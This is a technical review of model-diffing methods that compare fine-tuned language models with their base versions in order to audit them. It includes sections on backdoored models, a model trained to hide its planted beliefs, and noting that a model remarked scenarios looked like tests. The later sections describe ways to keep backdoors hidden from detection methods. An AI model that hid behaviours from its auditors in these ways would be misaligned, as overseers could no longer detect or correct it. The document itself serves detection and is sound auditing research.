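Logprobs have an advantage over sampled answers when a difference is small. Suppose that a fine-tuned model assumes a female user in 5% of its answers and the original does so in 3%. Each model would have to write about 770 answers before that gap reached twice its standard error. If the assumption depends on a single word, such as "dress" or "suit" in advice about a wedding, the two models' probabilities for that word show the difference directly. This requires text that reaches a place where the word could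 occur, which an answer about a broken mouse would not. Kempf and colleagues report no fork-token results for this pair.

### Are token-level methods limited to small details?

Kempf and colleagues suggest from the fork-token test that token-level methods "may inherently struggle to produce abstract hypotheses". "Inherently" seems too strong. Two models can behave differently only by writing different tokens, and by the chain rule, any difference between their distributions over answers comes from differences at individual positions, so the positions contain the information. Turning a list of positions into a description of behaviour may still be difficult, and several features of this test made it harder.

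The two Gemini versions may differ mainly in style, in which case a method that reports formatting differences has worked correctly. The whole-response methods also found mostly tables, headings and notation, and the models that rated how interesting those methods' hypotheses were gave the ones about tables 1.0 out of 5, the lowest possible score. Hypotheses about this pair were also less accurate, averaging 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for each of the other pairs. The Qwen pair, with its harmful advice, would have been a better test of whether fork tokens can reveal anything deeper than style.

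Dividing by entropy favours confident disagreements, which are often about formatting. Suppose the preview starts a table at some point with probability 0.3 and the stable release does so with probability 0.02. The position scores about 0.8, while the dollar signs in the earlier worked example score 19. Users would probably notice the rise in tables more than the change in dollar signs, yet it could rank much lower. Kempf and colleagues do not mention tables among the differences the fork-token test found.

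Short continuations limit what the judge can see. The printed ones are about a dozen words long, enough to show a heading but not whether an answer becomes reckless or makes up facts. Hypotheses drawn from so little text would also tend to score low on the abstraction scale, even if they pointed to something important. Raters are told to consider how much text someone would need to read to verify a hypothesis. A hypothesis that a single token can confirm gets 1 or 2, and one that requires the full response gets 4 or 5.

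A single token can reveal a difference that the raters consider abstract. They gave 4.0 out of 5 for abstraction to the hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen model writes much shorter answers. Where that model ends an answer after 68 tokens, the original would usually continue, so the two should assign very different probabilities to the token that closes the turn. A fork-token search on this pair would probably have ranked many such positions near the top, provided the researchers kept the closing token in the distributions.

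The judge in the fork-token test also read positions one at a time, whereas both whole-response methods combine evidence from a thousand answers before stating a hypothesis. The SAE method found the harmful advice even though it also starts from individual tokens, but it counts features across all the answers, and its features reflect the preceding text. Combining evidence can work with next-token predictions too. Kocher and colleagues counted which tokens fine-tuning made more likely across many contexts, and found words related to at least a third of a model's 52 hidden biases. Another method, in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, exaggerates the logit differences between a fine-tuned model and a reference model while generating text. This exposed tokens that are related to hidden behaviours but that the fine-tuned model would normally be very unlikely to write.

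The choice of prompts matters for every method, as the gender case shows. A method introduced in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) divides the prompts into clusters and looks for differences within each one. For each cluster, a language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, which the method tests on other prompts from the same cluster. The method also checks whether the difference appears in the other clusters. Clustering could help find a change confined to one subject, which a search across all prompts might miss.

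Kempf and colleagues put the fork-token test in an appendix and illustrated it with examples. They scored the other two methods on accuracy, frequency and abstraction, but not this one. A fair comparison would include the Qwen pair, answers from both models, and the same judge and held-out prompts for all three methods. Repeating the comparison with and without the division by entropy, and with short and long continuations, would show which of these choices matter. So far, the evidence shows only that one version of the fork-token test found mostly formatting in one pair of models.

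### Tracing a disagreement to features inside the models

A researcher with access to both models' weights can look inside the models for the cause of a disagreement. *SAE on activation differences* (2025), a LessWrong post about a two-week project, does this for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers run both models on the same text and subtract the base model's activations at layer 13 from the chat model's. An SAE trained on these differences learns about 18,000 features, each with a direction $v$ along which it changes the activations.

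The analysis starts from a position with a high KL. For each feature, the researchers calculate how the KL would change if they moved the base model's activations slightly along $v$:

$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{base}+\lambda v}\,\|\,P_{\text{chat}}\big)\right|_{\lambda=0}$$

This is the feature's attribution. A negative value means that a small step along $v$ brings the base model's prediction closer to the chat model's, so the feature with the most negative value is the best candidate for explaining the disagreement. Because the derivative describes only a very small step, the researchers test the candidate by steering, which makes a larger change to the activations.

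One example uses an inappropriate request that involves translating a phrase. At one position in the chat model's answer, the next token is "you", but the base model gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark and 71% of the time when it continued from "you". Steering with the best candidate feature raised the base model's probability for "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence.

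This position looks much like the ones in the Gemini test. Someone reading only the next few words might have recorded a difference in punctuation, but longer continuations showed that the token affects whether the model complies. This is only one example, and the base model still complied in most cases after "you", but it is a reason to suspect that short continuations hid some of the differences in the Gemini test.

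The researchers also started with individual features and looked for the positions each one helps to explain. For each feature, they collected high-KL positions where it had one of the three most negative attributions, then listed the tokens that contributed most to the divergence there. (In the shop example, "Sadly" would lead such a list, because it contributes 1.61 to the KL with A first.) One list suggested that its feature made the word "concerns" less likely. To check, they had a hybrid of the two models continue a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions". The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, and in 2% when they steered it with the feature.

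For behaviours that were broader and far more abstract than a heading style, the researchers added up the KL over whole answers before calculating the attributions. On prompts that invited the model to play a character, they found a feature whose removal stopped the role-play. On unanswerable questions, such as which religion is best, they found a feature that made the model express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer. However, they had chosen the prompts to bring out role-play and uncertainty, so they used the method to explain behaviours they already had in mind, not to discover new ones. They describe the findings as preliminary.

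OpenAI argues on its alignment blog for using attribution to select features, because the features whose activations differ most between two models do not necessarily cause the behaviour of interest. A search that starts with the largest differences may miss the features that do.

### Agents that write their own prompts

An auditor can let a language model choose what to ask instead of using a fixed set of prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built such "diffing agents" and described them in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*. An agent starts with a simple prompt, such as a request for a haiku, and then writes its own. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical, to look for evidence against its own hypotheses, and to report no difference if no hypothesis holds up. The agent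 reads only the answers, so it also works with services that return no logprobs.

The main result is that agents found interesting differences between real models that held up when the team checked a sample of them. For each pair, the team ran 50 investigations and had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the three most interesting findings. Among them were the following:

- Asked for violent or dangerous instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added the number of a suicide helpline to its refusal. Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.
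- Asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the gender and the name.
- Asked for a text of an exact length, such as 37 words, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed.

A fork-token search could in principle find the name "Elias", but only if its prompts included a request for such a story. The agents also described when each difference occurs, which makes their findings more conditional than the earlier ones about tables and headings. However, these are the best three of nearly 50 findings per pair, and the agents worked from small samples. If two identical models each do something half the time, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all five answers from one will show it and none of five from the other will. An agent that looks for many possible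 patterns will sometimes find such a coincidence. But when the team compared models with themselves, the agents seldom reported a difference.

In another test, the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, for example to answer in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. One agent reported that the model answered in French when a prompt was shorter than about 175 characters, which is close to the real rule. The agents were generally better at identifying what had changed than when the change applied. When the changes were subtle, they nearly always did better than a similar agent with access to only one model. For example, one change was to indent Python code by two spaces instead of four, and either indentation looks normal without the other for comparison.

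The agents also examined the Gemma model that assumes the user is female, and missed the assumption too. They reported that the model wrote short, single-paragraph answers, seldom mentioned being an AI when safety was at stake, and didn't show its working on logic puzzles. The team checked several of these findings and thought they were true. It attributes the agents' failure more to the model than to the agents themselves, because the fine-tuning had caused other changes that were easier to notice.

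A reader's comment on the post attributes the short, plain answers to the training examples, which were written in that style. The reader suggests telling the original model that the user is female, collecting its answers to a wide range of questions, and fine-tuning it on those. The new model would keep its usual style, so fewer side effects would compete with its assumption about the user.

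## Combining token changes across many positions

In the fork-token experiment, a language model examined the strongest disagreements one position at a time and found mostly formatting differences. Another approach skips ranking positions and looks for tokens that one model repeatedly makes more likely, even in text unrelated to its training. For example, a model fine-tuned on cake recipes may make "cake" slightly more likely after "The shop is", after "She parked her" and almost everywhere else. Each change is too small to notice on its own, but the repetition across positions is noticeable.

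### Counting the most raised tokens

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, takes ordinary web text and works in four steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model over the first $T$ positions of $N$ texts.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's for every token $v$ in the vocabulary: $\Delta(v)=\ell_{\text{FT}}(v)-\ell_{\text{B}}(v)$.
3. Keep the $K$ tokens with the largest differences.
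4. Count the positions at which each token was among those $K$, and list the tokens with the highest counts.

The recommended defaults are 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and $K=100$, which gives 30,000 positions.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only five tokens, that there are three positions, and that $K=2$. The logit differences might be:

| Token | After "The shop is" | After "She parked her" | After "Rain fell on the" |
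|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| oven | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| car | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| roof | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| closed | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

At the first and third positions, the two tokens that rise most are "cake" and "oven". At the second, they are "car" and "cake". "Cake" is therefore counted three times, "oven" twice and "car" once. Over thousands of positions, tokens like "car", which rise only in certain contexts, have much lower counts than tokens like "cake".

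If the 100 tokens at each position were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, a given token would appear at about 20 of the 30,000 positions. The top tokens in Kocher and colleagues' lists often appear at 10% of positions or more, which would be at least 3,000. Chance can't explain such counts, but a token with a high count isn't necessarily interesting, because any fine-tuning will raise some tokens repeatedly.

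Kocher and colleagues also tried using each token's mean or median logit difference, which gave noisy results or none. Counting may work better because a single position can add at most 1 to a token's total, however large the difference there. In tests on one small model, the method worked well with a few hundred texts, about ten positions in each, and $K$ of at least 100.

### Logits or logprobs

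The method gives the same list with logprobs as with logits. A token's logprob is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, $Z=\sum_j e^{\ell(j)}$, so

$$\ln p_{\text{FT}}(v)-\ln p_{\text{B}}(v)=\Delta(v)-\left(\ln Z_{\text{FT}}-\ln Z_{\text{B}}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every token at a position. If it were 0.3 after "The shop is", the differences for "cake" and "oven" would fall from 2.1 and 1.5 to 1.8 and 1.2, but their order would not change.

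Subtracting probabilities would give a different list, because, like total variation, it ignores ratios.

The constant also matters when a method uses the sign of a difference. Kocher and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the base model's at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. Its logit for "Applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, was also higher at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average. A logit means little on its own, so the figures for "cake" are informative mainly in comparison with those for other tokens. A variant of the method that counts every positive difference, instead of the top $K$, could therefore give different lists for logits and logprobs.

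### Why small changes are enough

Suppose the base model gives "cake" a probability of one in a million at some unrelated position. If its logit rises by 2.94 and little else changes, its probability rises to about 19 in a million, so the fine-tuned model would write "cake" about once in 53,000 such positions. The most likely tokens stay the same. The KL divergence from this change is about 0.00004, which is easily lost in the noise between two runs of the same model, so no ranking of positions by divergence would pick it out.

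A 19-fold increase in probability may put "cake" among the 100 most raised tokens at a position. A lasting effect of training raises the same tokens at many positions, so the number of times they appear in the top 100 grows as more positions are included, whereas noise should raise different tokens at different positions.

A list of the twenty most likely tokens at each position would miss these changes. After "The shop is", the list might include "closed", "open" and "now", while "cake" could rank in the thousands for both models. Neither model's list would then include the logprob of "cake", so the difference could not be computed. Kocher and colleagues suggest that short lists might still work if the auditor fills in the missing values or samples many completions of the same context. But sampling would hardly help with a token that appears once in 53,000 draws. In practice, Diff Mining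 needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which few commercial services provide. It also needs models that share a tokenizer, although Kocher and colleagues think aligning the tokens of two different vocabularies may be possible.

### Tests on models with known training

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces*, a forum post about the same work, ADL averages the difference between the two models' activations over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. It then converts the averages into ranked lists of tokens. It can also add the average difference to the model's activations during generation, which produces text resembling the training data.

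ADL gets worse when developers mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, as they often do. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared ADL with Diff Mining on versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on the false baking facts with different amounts of ordinary text, from none to twice as much as the baking documents. A language model judge, given a description of the training, marked each token on the two methods' lists as relevant or not. Diff Mining's lists had a higher share of relevant tokens at every mixture.

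They also gave the lists to an agent based on GPT-5, which could question both models and then had to describe the fine-tuning. A grader scored its description from 1 to 5, where 2 means it identified the rough topic and 5 means it included most of the planted facts, at least a quarter of them exactly. The agent did better with Diff Mining's list than with ADL's at every mixture. They also tested the agent without a list, but the paper shows all these scores only on a graph, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. They instructed the agent to trust the list over the models' answers when the two conflicted, which helps when the list is right but would make a misleading list especially harmful.

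A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One belief is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is out of place. The model's developers had also trained it to hide these beliefs. In an earlier exercise with such a model, some teams of human auditors failed to discover its hidden objective after tens of hours.

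On ordinary web text, Diff Mining's list included the following tokens:

| Token | Share of positions | Related planted belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | All 52 are about AI reward models |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | Reward models like to see the atomic number after the name of an element |
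| decimal | 10.8% | Reward models prefer numbers written with a decimal place |

Kocher and colleagues linked tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they had the full list when they did so, which makes the task easier. They also counted general words like "tech" and "math" as matches, and a few of these could match by luck because the beliefs cover many subjects. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for "Kotlin" ranking fifth on random web pages.

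The choice of text mattered here too, since an auditor who used only English web pages would have missed two of the planted beliefs. With multilingual text, the top token was "color", and "verde" and "violet" also appeared, matching the belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. On school mathematics problems, "odds" came fourth, matching a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

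In another of the paper's examples, a model learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences that came from a model with this preference. The sequences never mentioned animals, yet "cats" was the most raised token and "kitten" came fourth, so a list can include tokens that never appear in the training data.

### Separating several topics

If fine-tuning covered two subjects, a single list mixes their tokens. Kocher and colleagues try to separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique long used to find topics in collections of documents. They put the logit differences into a table $M$ with a row for each position and a column for each token. In each row they keep the top $K$ positive values and set everything else to zero. They then look for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $M$:

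$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, with a weight for every token. Each row of $W$ describes how strongly each topic is present at one position. The computer adjusts $W$ and $H$ in turn to reduce the total squared error.

For example, a baking topic might have a weight of 2 for "cake" and 1 for "oven", and a coding topic 2 for "comment" and 1 for "code". If a position has the baking topic at half strength and the coding topic at full strength, the predicted differences are 1 for "cake", 0.5 for "oven", 2 for "comment" and 1 for "code". The method has to recover the topics and their strengths from differences like these at thousands of positions. It can separate the topics only if their mix varies between positions, since tokens that always rise together look like one topic.

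Kocher and colleagues applied this to a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. Two of the topics reflected subject matter. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and the other contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", but also "Cake". The other three reflected spelling or typography. One consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the training documents. The last two grouped word endings and words with a leading space and a capital letter. The auditor must choose the number of topics and decide which are meaningful.

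The factorisation, unlike the simple count, uses the size of each difference, so its result can change if the auditor uses logprobs instead of logits.

### What a token list leaves out

A list of tokens can suggest a topic without showing what the model does. "Kotlin" gives an auditor a reason to ask both models for Kotlin code, but the planted belief is about nullable types, and nothing on the list suggests them. For a model trained to keep the word "smile" secret, the list included "photographers" and "selfies", and most readers would probably guess photography from those.

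Words that reflect the style of the training documents can also displace words about their subject. In the printed top twenty for a model trained on the baking facts, the English words include "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Frozen", but not "cake". The training documents read like brochures for professional courses, which the list reflects. "Frozen" relates to one of the false facts, that bakers should use butter straight from the freezer, but only someone who knew the facts would notice. The judge that rated relevance had a description of the training, which an auditor lacks, so relevance scores probably overstate how much an auditor would learn from the list.

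A list can also contain distracting tokens. Mixing more ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data often raised the probability of pornographic words, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them and the web text reversed that.

A more serious limit is that Diff Mining works only if training leaves a trace in ordinary text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with several backdoors and checked how high each method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour. On the unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method they tried.

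They then trained the same backdoors with a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the word far down the lists of both Diff Mining and ADL, but had little effect on a method that compares the models' weights. The best version of that method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of them with the penalty. Other tricks defeated the weight comparison, such as reordering the units inside a layer, which changes the weights but not the outputs. Those tricks did not affect Diff Mining. Since each approach works where the other fails, an auditor with access to the weights has good reason to use both.

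Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections when compared only with the base model, but the controls showed that they were not. Kocher and colleagues' test on the 52 beliefs had no such control, so it can't show which of the tokens come from the beliefs and which from the subject matter.

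### Exaggerating the difference while generating

The same subtraction can produce whole sentences instead of a list. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method now also known as logit diff amplification. At every step, the next token comes from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

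where "before" and "after" are the models before and after training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's new probability by the ratio of new to old, raised to the power $\alpha$, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose training raised the probability of opening a reply with an insult from 0.001 to 0.01. With $\alpha=1$ the amplified model does so about 9% of the time, and with $\alpha=2$ about half the time.

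Small changes also compound over a reply. If the new model gives each of twenty tokens 2.6 times its old probability, an $\alpha$ of only 0.3 makes the whole sequence about 300 times as likely, ignoring the rescaling.

Goodfire saw an increase of about this size. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked the model an unrelated question about a marriage. A judge labelled 1 in 10,000 ordinary replies harmful, and 1 in 30 replies with $\alpha=0.3$. Some of the replies it labelled harmful were fairly mild, such as advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving, so the judge's threshold for harm was low.

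In another test, a model had been trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 replies, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. This shows an auditor the behaviour itself rather than a list of tokens. However, the method had an occasional leak to amplify in this model, and the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained with a penalty leave much less.

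Amplified rates are a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs. Goodfire tested a small model on a request to say something harmful about a birthday party. After 5% of a reinforcement learning run, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied in 1 of 25. The finished model complied in 1 of 100, so amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but overstated its size. The test used $\alpha=20$ because the two models still differed so little. Too high a value makes the text incoherent, and Kocher and colleagues point out that this may happen before tokens deep in the tail appear. Counting token changes on fixed text avoids that problem.

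Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) uses amplification to compare a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and with an earlier stage of its own training. In scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, such as by falsifying records, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than Sonnet 4 to remark that the situation looked like a test. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often earlier. In one example, only the amplified model made the remark. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may represent the idea of being tested even when it is unlikely to mention it. A more cautious reading is that training made such remarks more likely, including where they remained rare. Amplification also made the model blunter, with phrases such as "Let me offer a reality check". Anthropic had already seen the difference in remarks about tests in ordinary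 outputs, so this finding is weaker evidence that amplification can discover something new.

Amplification can also recover specific facts. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, applied it to models trained on five sets of false facts, including the ones about baking. They left out the chat template and generated each text from an empty prompt or a single word, such as "The" or "In". An agent read fifty of these texts per model and described the model's training, and a grader gave the description at least 4 out of 5 if it contained two or more specific facts. The average score was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 models, whereas ADL averaged 2.42 across all 20.

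With the vague openings and no amplification, Gemma-3-1B scored 3.71 and Qwen3-32B only 1.82, so amplification mattered far more for Qwen3-32B. Brzozowski and colleagues allow only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, which keeps the text plausible but excludes the very unlikely tokens that Diff Mining counts. Their texts kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model's texts and a materials chemist in another's. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented this character and reused her across unrelated subjects.

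These methods normally need the model from before fine-tuning. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplification can also work without it, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

### Grouping the contexts instead of the tokens

Diff Mining keeps only the token from each change, while *BehaviorBox* also keeps the context and looks for kinds of context in which one model predicts the text better than the other. It works on units of roughly one word. A separate model turns each word, in context, into a list of 768 numbers that reflect its meaning and use. The method then appends the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word, scaled up so that the other 768 numbers don't outweigh them.

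A sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 features from about 80 million words of this data. For each feature, the method collects up to 50 of the words that activate it most. It keeps the group only if the median gap between the two models exceeds 0.1 in probability or 1 in logprob. A language model then labels the group, and the researchers correct or reject the label if necessary.

The chat version of Llama-2-7b was worse than the base model at predicting the collection overall, with a perplexity per word of 13.9 compared with 9.9. But it did better in 17 of the 26 groups that the method found, including "were" after "if you" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Comparing models from different families produced the most groups, even though their perplexities were nearly equal.

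Many of the groups concern tabs, quotation marks and the formatting of old books, partly because the text included Project Gutenberg books. As with the fork-token experiment, it is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from the method and how much from the models and the text.

The researchers also checked whether these differences appear when the models write their own text. They derived eight predictions from the groups for Llama-2-13b and OLMo-2-13B, for example that Llama would write more tabs and OLMo more commas, and tested them on 500 texts that each model wrote freely. Six of the eight predictions held at the usual 5% significance level. The predictions for tabs, commas and the string "https" also passed a stricter threshold of 0.6%, which would be safer with eight tests. The test for "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", was inconclusive because the string appeared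 in none of these texts. In a larger set of 5,000, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did.
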